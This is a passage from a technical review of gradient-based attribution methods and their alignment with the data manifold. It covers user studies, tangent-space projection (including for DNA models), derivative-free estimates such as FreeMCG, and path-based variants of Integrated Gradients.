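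The shapes are weak evidence. On MNIST32, every tangent vector is a combination of the same ten changes the decoder can make to the digit, so it will look like a change to a digit regardless of the classifier. The placement is more informative because the classifier's gradient determines how the ten changes combine.

Bordt and colleagues recruited 30 students, most with no machine learning experience, and did not mention explanations, attributions or manifolds to them. Each student compared pairs of pictures in three tasks and could also answer that the two were similar.

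| Dataset | Pictures compared | Question | Chose the more aligned | Chose the less aligned | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Input × Gradient and raw gradient | Which better highlights the object? | 217 | 36 | 47 |
| MNIST32 | Tangent and normal components | Which is more structured? | 580 | 0 | 20 |
| MNIST32 | Two attributions for the same image | Which is more structured? | 315 | 143 | 142 |

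The unanimous result is the least informative because the instructions illustrated "structured" with the letter A and "unstructured" with randomly placed red and blue dots, which normal components look much like. In the CIFAR10 task, the two methods differed in alignment, with mean tangent fractions of 0.43 and 0.27, but some of the sharpness of Input × Gradient may come from the photograph itself, as Smilkov and colleagues warned.

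The remaining comparison was between two complete attributions for the same digit, whose tangent fractions differed only modestly, averaging 0.38 and 0.32. When students had a preference, they chose the more aligned attribution 69% of the time. This is decent evidence that alignment makes attributions look more structured, though all 600 answers came from the same 30 people.

None of the questions was about the classifier, so the students did not have to predict its output, find an error in it or work out which features it used. In the workshop version, Bordt and colleagues take the CIFAR10 result as evidence that aligned attributions are "more explanatory". This overstates the result. If a classifier recognises horses partly by the grass around them, an attribution that highlights only the horse would do better in the study than one that also highlights the grass, even though it explains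 the classifier less well.

### An accurate classifier with misaligned gradients

Bordt and colleagues prove that perfect accuracy does not guarantee that a classifier's gradient aligns with the data manifold. For any number of input dimensions above one, they construct a manifold and a classifier with zero test error whose gradient is tangent to the manifold with probability above 0.49 and normal to it with probability above 0.49.

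As a two-dimensional example, suppose the data lie on the outline of a square, with positive labels on the right half, negative labels on the left half, and a narrow gap between the classes. The classifier that separates the classes by the widest margin uses only the horizontal coordinate, so its gradient is horizontal everywhere. The gradient is therefore tangent to the outline along the top and bottom sides, which make up half of it, and normal to the outline along the other two sides.

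In higher dimensions, the manifold is a closed curve that follows the edges of a hypercube, alternating between steps in the first coordinate and steps in the others. The label depends only on the sign of the first coordinate. Rounding off the corners and leaving a gap between the classes lowers the probability slightly, from 0.5 to 0.49. Bordt and colleagues adapted the proof from *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021). It uses an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, and earlier work had linked training such a network to the widest-margin solution. They also ran a simulation with an ordinary two-layer network.

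The theorem shows what can happen on a specially built manifold, so it doesn't estimate how common the problem is. The face networks of Peng and colleagues provide some evidence on that. Their alignment stayed roughly constant across different levels of accuracy, so better classification did not improve alignment there either.

The square also raises a difficulty for the 2022 wording. The gradient is normal to the manifold on the square's left and right sides, yet it correctly shows that the classifier uses only horizontal position, which a person could easily understand. Under the "necessary criterion", however, the gradient would not count as an explanation there, because a small horizontal step from either side leads to a point that never occurs in the data. Bordt and colleagues accept this consequence in general terms, holding that components with no meaningful relation to the data are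 not explanations "even if they were highly salient to the model". This is a decision about what to call an explanation, so no experiment on how attributions look could confirm it.

### Why alignment is not enough

Bordt and colleagues show that alignment with the tangent space is not a sufficient criterion for judging explanations. Their example is a procedure that ignores the classifier and returns a random vector from the tangent space. Its tangent fraction is always 1 and its pictures look structured, but it would fail even a basic sanity check because its output does not depend on the classifier's learned parameters. They conclude that an explanation must relate to both the model and the data, and the tangent fraction measures only the relation to the data.

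Optimising an attribution for alignment creates a less extreme version of the problem, because a high score is then no longer evidence of quality. Simpson and colleagues do this with Integrated Gradients, using gradient descent to find, for each image, the reference input that minimises the attribution's normal component. In their examples, the squared tangent fraction rose above 0.91, against at most 0.24 with the usual references, and the pictures became much clearer. The attribution still depends on the classifier, but the search selects the reference for its effect on the picture, without checking that it is a sensible basis for comparison. Simpson and colleagues did not test faithfulness or, despite the paper's title, how users react.

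Alignment can also arise in a network that has learned nothing general about the classes. When Bordt and colleagues trained a network on MNIST32 with random labels, its gradients still reflected some of the manifold's structure.

On MNIST32, Bordt and colleagues ranked pixels by how far each one lies in the tangent space, without using the classifier's gradient. In the remove-and-retrain test, this ranking identified important pixels more accurately than any of the four attribution methods, probably because nearly everything that varies in these images is part of the digit. In an image with a second, irrelevant object, lying in the tangent space would no longer indicate importance, since that object can also change realistically. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* introduces a dataset of this kind, BlockMNIST, and shows that the gradients of standard networks often fail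 to pick out the part of the image that determines the label.

Srinivas and colleagues, one of whom was first author on the paper that proposed the original hypothesis, revised it to deal with such cases. Changing the carpet to a lawn in a photograph of a cat can be realistic, but the change carries no information about the label if cats and dogs appear on the same backgrounds. They therefore separate each image into a signal and a distractor. The signal is the smallest set of pixels that leaves everything outside it statistically independent of the label. The signal manifold contains only the variation in those pixels. The revised hypothesis is that gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie on this manifold.

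Srinivas and colleagues support the revision with a proof that the gradients of the best possible classifier, one based on the true distribution of every class, lie on the signal manifold. The distractor does not help such a classifier, so changing the distractor does not affect its output. Ordinary MNIST has no distractor by this definition, which would explain why the data manifold was such a good guide to important pixels there.

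Testing the revision is harder, because nobody knows which pixels of a photograph are signal. Srinivas and colleagues used an automatic measure of visual similarity to compare gradients with the directions that make an image more probable under a diffusion model. This method does not need a small latent space, and they applied it to photographs from ImageNet as well as CIFAR10. But those directions cover the background as well as the object, so the comparison cannot distinguish the signal manifold from the data manifold. In a smaller experiment that can distinguish them, they added the letter A to MNIST images as a distractor and found that a standard network responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit.

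Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge a limit of this definition. In a dataset with many varied classes, the background often helps to predict the label, since a photograph of deep space is unlikely to contain a dog. Every pixel then belongs to the signal, so the signal manifold coincides with the data manifold, and even a perfect classifier's gradient may highlight the whole image.

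## Projecting a gradient onto the data manifold

Projecting a gradient takes only simple arithmetic once the tangent space is known. The tangent space must be estimated for photographs, but DNA models are a simpler case because their input format determines part of the tangent space exactly.

### DNA models, where the constraint is exact

A DNA model usually receives four numbers for each position in a sequence, one for each nucleotide (A, C, G and T). The nucleotide that occurs there has the value 1 and the other three have the value 0, so the four numbers sum to one in every real sequence. A change preserves this sum only if its four entries add up to zero. The normal direction is the one that raises all four numbers equally, and removing it from the gradient means subtracting the mean of the four derivatives:

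$$\tilde g_n = g_n - \frac{1}{4} \sum_{m} g_m .$$

If the derivatives for A, C, G and T are (0.9, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3), subtracting their mean, 0.6, gives the projected gradient (0.3, −0.1, 0.1, −0.3). A position cannot gain one nucleotide without losing another, but the raw derivatives are all positive, as if more of any nucleotide would raise the output. The projected gradient shows that A and G raise the output more than average at this position, while C and T raise it less.

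In this example, projection reduces the squared length of the gradient from 1.64 to 0.20, a loss of 88%. A random gradient would lose only a quarter on average, since one direction in four is normal to the manifold. The removed component cannot affect predictions on real DNA. Adding $c\,(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T - 1)$ to the model adds $c$ to all four derivatives but leaves those predictions unchanged, because the bracket is always zero on real DNA. Anders and colleagues used this construction for fairwashing, and here the function is known exactly.

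Differences between components of the projected gradient also estimate the effects of mutations. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* uses gradients for this purpose in RNA. To first order, replacing nucleotide $j$ with nucleotide $b$ changes the output by $g_b - g_j$, and subtracting the mean from both components leaves this difference unchanged. In the example, replacing A with T changes the output by about −0.6, using either the raw gradient (0.3 − 0.9) or the projected one (−0.3 − 0.3).

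*In silico* saturation mutagenesis is the slower way to find these effects. It makes every possible single mutation and reruns the model each time. *Decoding exon inclusion in the human brain reveals more divergent splicing mechanisms* applies it to 9,929 exons, the stretches of a gene that can remain in the finished RNA, and centres the results by subtracting the mean prediction over the four nucleotides at each position. If $S(x) + g_n - g_j$ approximates the prediction with nucleotide $n$ in place of $j$, subtracting the mean over $n$ leaves exactly $\tilde g_n$. So the projected gradient is a first-order estimate of the centred mutation score. It takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas mutagenesis takes 3,000 runs for a sequence of 1,000 nucleotides. *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments* connects mutagenesis with a gradient correction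 for genomic models in a similar way, and finds the approximation robust to changes in the model, its random starting weights and the size of the dataset.

Two problems remain even when the constraint is known exactly. A gradient describes an infinitesimal change, while a mutation is a jump from one nucleotide to another, so the gradient's estimate of a mutation's effect fails where the output levels off. The constraint is also weak because it removes only one of the four directions at each position and still allows mutations that no living organism would carry.

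The same idea works on a model's outputs. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) considers predictions that lie on a circle, where only movement along the circle changes the final answer. It therefore drops the radial part of the output gradient before tracing the prediction back to the input.

### Orthogonal projection and the latent step

For photographs, researchers usually estimate the tangent space with a generative model. Let $D$ be its decoder, $z$ the code of an image, and $g$ the classifier's input gradient at $D(z)$. The decoder Jacobian $J$ has one row for each input value and one column for each entry of the code. Each column shows how the image changes when one entry of the code increases slightly. A small change $u$ in the code changes the image by about $Ju$, so the tangent vectors are the linear combinations of the columns.

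The orthogonal projection of $g$ is the tangent vector closest to it. To find it, choose $u$ to minimise $\|g - Ju\|^2$. Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives

$$J^\top J \, u = J^\top g .$$

If no column of $J$ is a combination of the others, this equation has a single solution for $u$, and multiplying it by $J$ gives the projection:

$$P g = J (J^\top J)^{-1} J^\top g .$$

The remainder, $g - Pg$, is at right angles to every column of $J$ and is therefore the normal component.

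The coefficients in $u$ can also be informative. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (2017) does this calculation with geometric transformations of an image, such as rotation, instead of a learned decoder. Each column of $J$ then corresponds to a known transformation, and $u$ gives the combination of them that comes closest to the gradient.

Many methods take a gradient step in latent space instead. By the chain rule, the gradient of the class score with respect to the code is $J^\top g$. A step of size $\eta$ along it changes the code by $\eta J^\top g$ and the image by about

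$$\eta \, J J^\top g .$$

Peng and colleagues call $JJ^\top$ an "unnormalized projector". It always produces a tangent vector, but the result equals the orthogonal projection only if the columns of $J$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

Suppose, for example, that an image has three pixels and its code has two entries, with

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

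The decoder cannot change the third pixel, so the gradient's third entry, 5, lies entirely in the normal component. Here $J^\top g = (2, 1)$, and $J^\top J$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. The orthogonal projection is (1, 1, 0), while the latent step moves the image along (4, 1, 0). The classifier is equally sensitive to the first two pixels, but the latent step changes the first four times as much as the second. This is because the decoder stretches the first direction by a factor of 2, which enters once through $J^\top$ and again through $J$.

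Each vector raises the score most under a different measure of distance. If the image moves one unit in pixel space, the score rises by about 1.41 along the orthogonal projection and 1.21 along the latent step. If the code moves one unit in latent space, the score rises by 1.79 along the projection and 2.24 along the latent step.

The latent step also depends on the units of the code. Rescaling the first entry of the code so that the first column of $J$ becomes (1, 0, 0) changes the latent step from (4, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 0), even though the decoder still produces the same surface of images and the orthogonal projection is still (1, 1, 0).

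The stretching can still be useful. Training pushes the codes towards a standard Gaussian, so the directions that the decoder stretches tend to be those in which real images vary most. For a linear decoder with standard Gaussian codes, $JJ^\top$ is the covariance matrix of the generated data. The latent step therefore emphasises common kinds of variation, which suits the repeated steps that produce counterfactuals. The orthogonal projection seems better for attribution, because the relative sizes of its entries reflect how the classifier responds to pixel changes within the tangent space, not how the code is scaled.

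The orthogonal projection needs more memory than a latent step. Peng and colleagues used the decoder from Stable Diffusion, whose Jacobian has 12,288 rows and 256 columns for a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. Storing the tangent spaces of about 2,700 images took roughly 30 gigabytes, so they limited the analysis to 100 of the dataset's 1,000 people. At 224 by 224 pixels, the same decoder's Jacobian would have about 470 million entries per image. A latent step needs no stored matrix, since backpropagation through the classifier and the decoder gives $J^\top g$ directly.

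### How much of the gradient survives

The two ordinary face networks that Peng and colleagues tested had gradients barely better aligned with the data manifold than chance. Even for the better-aligned network, projection would keep only 3.1% of the gradient's squared length, compared with 2.1% for a random vector. The remaining part probably still contains a good deal of noise, because some of the noise lies within the 256-dimensional tangent space.

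Peng and colleagues also measured the gradient of the classification loss, which is a weighted sum of the gradients of the class scores. They used images generated by two GANs, so every image lay exactly on the generator's surface and no encoder was needed to find its code. The loss gradients scored only slightly above chance for both GANs. The chance level was 0.090 for the GAN with a 100-entry code and 64 by 64 images, and 0.058 for the one with a 512-entry code and 224 by 224 images.

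They then changed the codes step by step to raise the classifier's confidence that an image showed a chosen person. The confidence rose steadily, but the tangent fraction stayed low throughout. A classifier's confidence can therefore increase as an image moves along the generator's surface, even while its gradient points almost entirely off that surface. The surface only estimates the manifold of faces, and with so few code entries it must omit some realistic variation, so part of the gradient measured as normal to the surface may be tangent to the true manifold.

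Averaging the gradients of 50 slightly altered copies of an image raised the tangent fraction, whether the alterations were random noise or small crops, flips and rotations. Averaging cancels the parts of a gradient that fluctuate between neighbouring inputs, but a component normal to the manifold remains if it is the same across those inputs.

### Tangent directions taken straight from the data

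Tangent directions can also be computed without a generative model. *Persistent Classification* (2024) extracts a set of component vectors from the dataset and projects every gradient onto their span. This takes little compute because all images share one set of directions, but it treats the manifold as flat. For example, data on a circle vary in both dimensions of the plane, so their components span the whole plane and the projection removes nothing.

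A curved manifold needs a separate estimate of its tangent directions at each point. The usual tool is local principal component analysis, which takes a point's nearest neighbours and finds the directions in which they vary most. Mahler, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent*, tried it on points around a circle, with more noise in some places than others. Whether it used 20, 40 or 60 neighbours, it found the tangent where the data were clean but not where they were noisy. Their alternative looks for a field of directions that varies as smoothly as possible across the whole dataset, so the clean regions help determine the direction in the noisy ones.

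Mahler and colleagues applied this method to simulated images of seven types of vehicle. They varied the camera's viewing direction and downward angle in one-degree steps, so they knew two tangent directions were appropriate. They then projected the classifier's gradient onto the two smoothest directions. The projected gradient was several orders of magnitude shorter than the raw one. The number of dimensions explains about two of those orders, because a random vector in the space of 128 by 128 colour images would keep only about 0.6% of its length when projected onto two directions.

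The small tangent component still pointed to a real weakness. Mahler and colleagues started from a correctly classified pickup truck, near a decision boundary, with the camera pointing 30 degrees downward. They followed the projected gradient, returning to the manifold after each step, and reached a view at about 39 degrees that the network misclassified. Since they had images for every angle, they could confirm that the network failed throughout that region. The result matters because the tangent component led to the failure and expressed it as a change of camera angle that a person can understand. The failure itself is unsurprising, since the network had trained only on angles between 10 and 30 degrees. The method also depends on densely sampled views, which Mahler and colleagues acknowledge real datasets rarely provide.

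### Estimating a projected gradient from outputs alone

The methods above all need the classifier's gradient, which outsiders usually cannot compute for a commercial system. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI*, estimate a tangent gradient using only the classifier's outputs and a separate diffusion model. Their method, FreeMCG, has four steps:

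1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each. For attributions, Kim and colleagues used seven noise levels with 100 copies at each.
2. Denoise each copy with a single pass through the diffusion model. The results are variations on the original image that should lie near the data manifold.
3. Run the classifier on every variation and record its scores for all classes.
4. Compute the covariance between the pixel values and the scores across the variations.

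Let $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(K)}$ be the variations, $\bar x$ their mean, $f(x^{(k)})$ the vector of class scores for variation $k$, and $\bar f$ the mean of those vectors. The estimate for class $c$ is

$$g_{\text{Free}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k \, (x^{(k)} - \bar x), \qquad a_k = (e_c - p) \cdot (f(x^{(k)}) - \bar f),$$

where $p$ contains the classifier's probabilities for the original image and $e_c$ has a 1 for class $c$ and 0 elsewhere. A variation that favours class $c$ more than average gets a positive weight, and one that favours it less gets a negative weight. The estimate is a weighted sum of differences between realistic images, so it can contain only changes that occur among those images. To draw an attribution, Kim and colleagues average it over the colour channels and plot the absolute value.

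Suppose the classifier gives four classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. For the top class, $e_c - p$ is (0.3, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1). These entries always sum to zero, so adding the same function to every class score does not change FreeMCG's estimate, although it can change the gradient of a single score. The log probabilities differ from the scores only by such an added function, so someone without access to the raw scores can use the log probabilities and get the same result.

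Two theorems justify the estimate. The first assumes that the manifold is locally linear, meaning that it coincides with its tangent space near the image, and that all the variations lie on it. Under these assumptions, multiplying any gradient by the covariance matrix $C$ of the variations gives an approximately tangent vector, because the result is a combination of the differences $x^{(k)} - \bar x$, which are tangent.

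The second theorem removes the need for the gradient. It assumes that the second derivatives of the scores are bounded and that every variation lies within a distance $\delta$ of the mean. Under these conditions,

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (x^{(k)} - \bar x)(f(x^{(k)}) - \bar f)^\top = C \, \nabla f(\bar x)^\top + O(\delta^3).$$

The proof replaces each score with its linear approximation around $\bar x$, and the constant terms vanish because the differences from the mean average to zero. The matrix $C$ shrinks with $\delta^2$, so the relative error is of order $\delta$, and halving the spread of the variations roughly halves the relative error.

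The circle shows both theorems at work. Take the point (1, 0) and a model with gradient (3, 1), and approximate points on the circle by (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The model's scores there are 3.1 and 2.9, with a mean of 3. The covariance between positions and scores is

$$\frac{1}{2}\big[0.1 \cdot (0, 0.1) + (-0.1) \cdot (0, -0.1)\big] = (0, 0.01),$$

which has the same direction as the true tangent component (0, 1). Its length is smaller by a factor of 0.01, the variance of the two points.

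With more than one tangent direction, the variance also changes the direction of the estimate. If the variations came from small random changes to a latent code, their covariance matrix would be proportional to $JJ^\top$. Like the latent step, Kim and colleagues' estimate gives more weight to directions in which the variations differ most, although they describe it as the gradient projected onto the manifold.

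The number of variations also limits how many directions they can cover. Subtracting their mean leaves $K$ differences that sum to zero, so 100 variations cover at most 99 independent directions. This may be enough if ImageNet photographs have only 26 to 43 dimensions, although chance correlations between pixels and scores still add noise. In a test on counterfactuals for 100 images, Kim and colleagues found that results improved as they increased the number of variations from 10 to 100 and levelled off between 100 and 200. Attributions, which they did not test this way, may need a different number.

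Kim and colleagues tested the faithfulness of FreeMCG's attributions with ROAD, which removes pixels in order of their supposed importance, fills the gaps using neighbouring pixels, and records how quickly the classifier's performance falls. On both ImageNet and chest X-rays, performance fell faster with FreeMCG's rankings than with those of the raw gradient, Integrated Gradients or Input × Gradient. Methods that find important regions by removing parts of the image still did better, as expected, since ROAD does the same.

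They also measured sensitivity, which is how much an attribution changes when the input changes slightly, and complexity, which is lower when the attribution concentrates on fewer pixels. RISE and SHAP in this table are removal-based methods.

| Method | Average sensitivity | Maximum sensitivity | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 1.09 | 2.16 | 10.40 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.32 | 2.51 | 10.08 |
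| Input × Gradient | 1.43 | 2.80 | 10.05 |
| RISE | 0.68 | 0.71 | 10.53 |
| SHAP | 9.11 | 17.16 | 10.58 |
| FreeMCG | 0.40 | 0.60 | 10.41 |

FreeMCG was the most stable method by a clear margin but no less complex than the raw gradient. Its stability may come partly from averaging over hundreds of variations, which makes an attribution more stable even without the manifold constraint. The table does not include SmoothGrad, which also averages but without that constraint, and would help separate the two effects. Stability also does not establish faithfulness, since an attribution that never changed would have a sensitivity of zero.

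### Errors in the estimated tangent space

A small error in the estimated tangent space can badly distort the projected gradient when the gradient's normal component is large. At (1, 0) on the circle, the true tangent direction is vertical. Suppose the estimate tilts one degree towards the horizontal. Projecting the gradient (3, 1) onto it gives a vector of length 1.05 instead of 1, which hardly matters. Projecting (203, 1), the gradient of the manipulated model in the fairwashing example, gives a length of 4.54, and more than three quarters of that comes from the normal component.

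FreeMCG would avoid this problem if its variations lay exactly on the manifold. Two classifiers that agree on all realistic inputs would then give the variations the same scores, and so get the same estimate, however much their gradients differed off the manifold. One-step denoising does not quite put the variations on the manifold, because it returns an average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, and an average of points on a curved surface generally lies off the surface. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on the unit circle, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), is about 0.29 inside it.

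In photographs, this averaging appears as blur, which gets worse with more noise. Kim and colleagues say the one-step result is a fairly good approximation up to moderate noise levels, yet their attributions use levels up to 70% of the way through the diffusion process. They found they needed several levels to capture both coarse and fine features. At the higher levels, the variations are probably too blurred and too widely spread to satisfy the assumptions of either theorem. VAEs also tend to produce smooth images. If a decoder cannot vary fine texture, projection removes the classifier's response to texture, even where real texture helps predict the label.

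**Curvature.** Estimating tangent directions from neighbouring points requires choosing a neighbourhood size. Very close neighbours may differ mostly by noise, while distant ones lie along a curve instead of a line. Even without noise, three points spaced half a radian apart on the circle have about 2% as much variance in the normal direction as in the tangent direction. Curvature also limits how far one can follow a projected gradient, so Mahler and colleagues return to the manifold after each step.

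Using too few tangent directions excludes realistic changes, while using too many admits unrealistic ones. Extra directions are a particular problem for orthogonal projection because it ignores how much the decoder's output changes along each one. Suppose that the code in the three-pixel example has a third entry that changes the third pixel by only 0.001 per unit. The columns of $J$ now span all three dimensions, so orthogonal projection returns the whole gradient, (1, 1, 5), while the latent step is still almost exactly (4, 1, 0). Anyone using orthogonal projection must therefore decide how weak a direction can be and still count. Mahler and colleagues could choose two directions because they controlled the camera, but nobody knows the right number for ordinary photographs.

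The generator cannot reproduce a real photograph exactly, so encoding and decoding it gives a slightly different image. If the gradient is taken at the photograph and the tangent space at the reconstruction, the two do not quite match. Taking both at the reconstruction avoids this but explains the prediction for a different image. Bordt and colleagues avoided the mismatch by training and testing their classifiers on generated or reconstructed images, but a doctor who wants to understand a prediction for a particular X-ray cannot do that. The mismatch is worst for rare features. If the third pixel in the example shows an abnormality that was absent from the generator's training data, the decoder may be unable to change that pixel. In that case, projection returns (1, 1, 0), which omits the pixel to which the classifier responds most strongly.

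## Integrating gradients along a path near the data

Projection corrects the gradient at a single point, but the gradient there may be zero even for a feature that matters, because the model's output has levelled off. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by adding up gradients along a path from a reference input, called the baseline, to the actual input. The result depends on the model's behavior at every image along the path, so several newer methods try to keep those images realistic.

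### Integrated Gradients and completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution of input $i$, for a model $f$ and a baseline $x'$, as

$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)\, dt .$$

The integral is the average derivative along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$, and the factor in front is how much input $i$ changes along that line. A sum over 20 to 300 evenly spaced points usually comes within 5% of the integral.

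"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives an example of an output that levels off, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero. On the line from a baseline of 0 to $x = 2$, the derivative is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1.

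That is exactly the change in the output. The same holds with many inputs, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i A_i = f(x) - f(x') .$$

The proof uses the chain rule. At each point of the path, the rate at which $f$ changes is the sum of its partial derivatives, each multiplied by the rate at which its input changes. Integrating this rate along the path gives the total change in $f$.

### How the path divides the credit

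Nothing in that proof requires a straight line. For any smooth path $\gamma(t)$ from the baseline to the input,

$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t)) \; \gamma_i'(t)\, dt$$

also satisfies completeness. The path has no effect on the total, but it can change how much of it each input gets.

For $f = x_1 x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), both inputs equal $t$ along the straight path. Both derivatives therefore equal $t$, and each input's attribution is $\int_0^1 t\,dt = 1/2$. Suppose the path instead changes $x_1$ first and then $x_2$. While $x_1$ changes, $x_2$ is still 0, so the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 0. While $x_2$ changes, $x_1$ is already 1, so the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is 1. The attributions on this path are (0, 1).

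The attributions here depend on the path because the inputs interact. If $f$ were a sum of separate functions of each input, every path would give the same attributions.

A path that doubles back can even give nonzero attributions to inputs that end where they started. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) gives an example using the same function and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) through (0, 1) and (1, 1). The output and $x_2$ are both 0 at each end, yet the attributions are (1, −1). The straight line would give (0, 0). This matters for curved paths through realistic images, where a pixel may well brighten and then darken again.

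Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by proving that it is the only path that always gives equal credit to two inputs that play the same role in the model and have the same values. That is a good reason to prefer it if nothing is known about the data. But if real data never contain $x_2$ without $x_1$, changing $x_1$ first is the only realistic order, so there is at least a case for (0, 1).

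### From a black image to a photograph

The usual baseline for images is black, so every point on the straight line is a darkened copy of the photograph. The classifier has probably seen few images at a tenth of the original brightness in training. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) object in *Manifold Integrated Gradients* that scaling all pixels at the same rate treats them as independent, whereas in real images they vary together.

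*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the output hardly changed between 30% and 100% of full brightness, so nearly all the total credit came from darker images. The gradient remained large over the whole range, about ten times the rate at which the output changed along the path. It therefore pointed mostly in directions unrelated to the path. These directions were similar from one step to the next, so their contributions did not average out. Pixels that made no difference to the prediction ended up with positive or negative credit, which cancelled only when summed over all pixels.

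Their remedy, Guided Integrated Gradients, uses the classifier's gradients to choose the path. At each step, it moves only the 10% of unfinished pixels with the smallest absolute derivatives towards their final values. This reduces the noise, but the intermediate images mix finished pixels with black ones and are arguably less realistic than darkened photographs. Kapishnikov and colleagues limit the problem by forcing the path back to the straight line at a chosen number of anchor points, but they note that each anchor may land in a high-gradient region, which the method is supposed to avoid.

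### Paths through a generative model

A generative model can also keep the images realistic. Jha and colleagues introduced Enhanced Integrated Gradients in 2020, with RNA splicing as their case study. The method encodes the baseline and the input with an autoencoder, draws a straight line between the two codes, and decodes the points along it. It then applies the same attribution formula along the path of decoded images. *Denoising Diffusion Path* builds the path with an auxiliary diffusion model instead.

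A straight line between codes can still take a long way round on the decoded surface, because the decoder stretches some parts of latent space more than others. Zaher and colleagues therefore look for the shortest path on the surface itself. If a path $z(t)$ in latent space has velocity $z'(t)$, the image changes at speed $\|J z'(t)\|$, where $J$ is the decoder Jacobian, and the length of the path is

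$$L = \int_0^1 \sqrt{z'(t)^\top J^\top J \, z'(t)}\; dt .$$

Manifold Integrated Gradients represents the path by a series of codes and adjusts them to minimise a closely related energy. Minimising this energy also keeps the speed along the path constant. Where the surface is nearly flat, the result is close to that of Enhanced Integrated Gradients.

Zaher and colleagues tested the method on photographs of pets and flowers. On the pets, small changes to the input changed the attribution by at most 0.17, compared with 0.87 for Integrated Gradients. Infidelity, which measures how badly an attribution predicts the effect of altering the image, fell from 7.65 to 1.86. The flower results were similar. Zaher and colleagues also altered images to make Integrated Gradients produce misleading attributions, and the new method's attributions changed much less. This is weaker evidence than it looks,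 because the attack targeted the straight path and nobody designed one against the curved path.

The set-up also favoured the method. Like Bordt and colleagues, Zaher and colleagues trained their classifiers on an autoencoder's reconstructions, so the classifiers had learned from decoded images.

### Guidance in latent space

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, combine the two ideas. They let the classifier guide the path, as Kapishnikov and colleagues do, but apply the guidance to the entries of a latent code instead of to pixels. The algorithm, with the settings from their main experiments, works as follows:

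1. Encode the black image and the photograph as codes $z'$ and $z$, and start at $z'$.
2. Decode the current code and compute the derivative of the class probability with respect to each entry of the code, $J^\top \nabla f$.
3. Select the 5% of entries with the smallest absolute derivatives.
4. Move those entries a fixed fraction of the way towards their values in $z$ and leave the others alone. Repeat from step 2 until the path is one step short of its 200.
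5. Put the original black image at the start of the sequence of decoded images and the original photograph at the end.
6. For each step, multiply every pixel's derivative by the change in that pixel, and add up the products over the path.

**The drift proposition.** Their argument against guidance in pixel space is geometric. Moving a few pixels while the rest stay fixed rarely matches a tangent direction, because realistic changes usually involve many pixels at once. The step $\Delta x$ therefore has a normal part $\Delta x_\perp$. How large this can be before the image leaves the manifold depends on the manifold's reach $\tau$, the largest distance within which every point has a unique nearest point on the manifold. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1, because its centre is equally close to all of it. For a step that starts on the manifold and is no longer than $\tau/2$, they prove that

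$$\|\Delta x_\perp\| > \frac{\|\Delta x\|^2}{\tau} \quad \Rightarrow \quad x + \Delta x \text{ is off the manifold.}$$

This is because the manifold can bend away from its tangent space by at most $\|\Delta x\|^2 / 2\tau$ over a distance $\|\Delta x\|$. For example, lowering only the first coordinate of the point (0.6, 0.8) on the circle by 0.1 gives a step whose normal part is 0.06, well above the threshold of 0.01. The new point (0.5, 0.8) lies about 0.057 inside the circle.

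The proposition is correct but too narrow for the argument, because it applies only to steps that start on the manifold, and a path from a black image probably does not start there. Kim, Lim and colleagues then bound the final distance from the manifold by the sum of the normal parts plus a curvature term, and conclude that the deviation becomes significant. An upper bound cannot show this, since successive normal parts may cancel.

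To show that the latent path does better, they assume a perfect autoencoder. It reconstructs every image on the manifold exactly, its decoder produces all images on the manifold and no others, and the columns of $J$ are always linearly independent. Every latent path then stays on the manifold, and every small change to the code moves the image in a tangent direction.

Real autoencoders satisfy this only loosely. One of the four tested, from Stable Diffusion, encodes a 256 by 256 pixel image as 4,096 numbers. That is about a hundred times the 26 to 43 dimensions estimated for ImageNet, so many codes must decode to something other than a photograph.

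Their measurements agree with that. On ImageNet, they checked whether each image on the path was close to real photographs in the classifier's internal features. The share that passed rose from 40% with guidance in pixel space to 57% in latent space, though 43% still failed. They also found that the path's images were on average 28.5% perceptually closer to the photograph. As they partly acknowledge, this is a poor measure of realism, because any path that approaches the photograph quickly scores well.

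Averaged over the whole path and 100 images, confidence in the correct class was at most 0.051 for each of the three classifiers. If a classifier had recognised the object during the second half of the path, its average would have been many times higher. Nearly all of the change in output must therefore happen close to the end, and by completeness, so must nearly all of the net credit. Kim, Lim and colleagues see this as a strength because the object is fully formed by then, but it also means that most of the path contributes little to the total.

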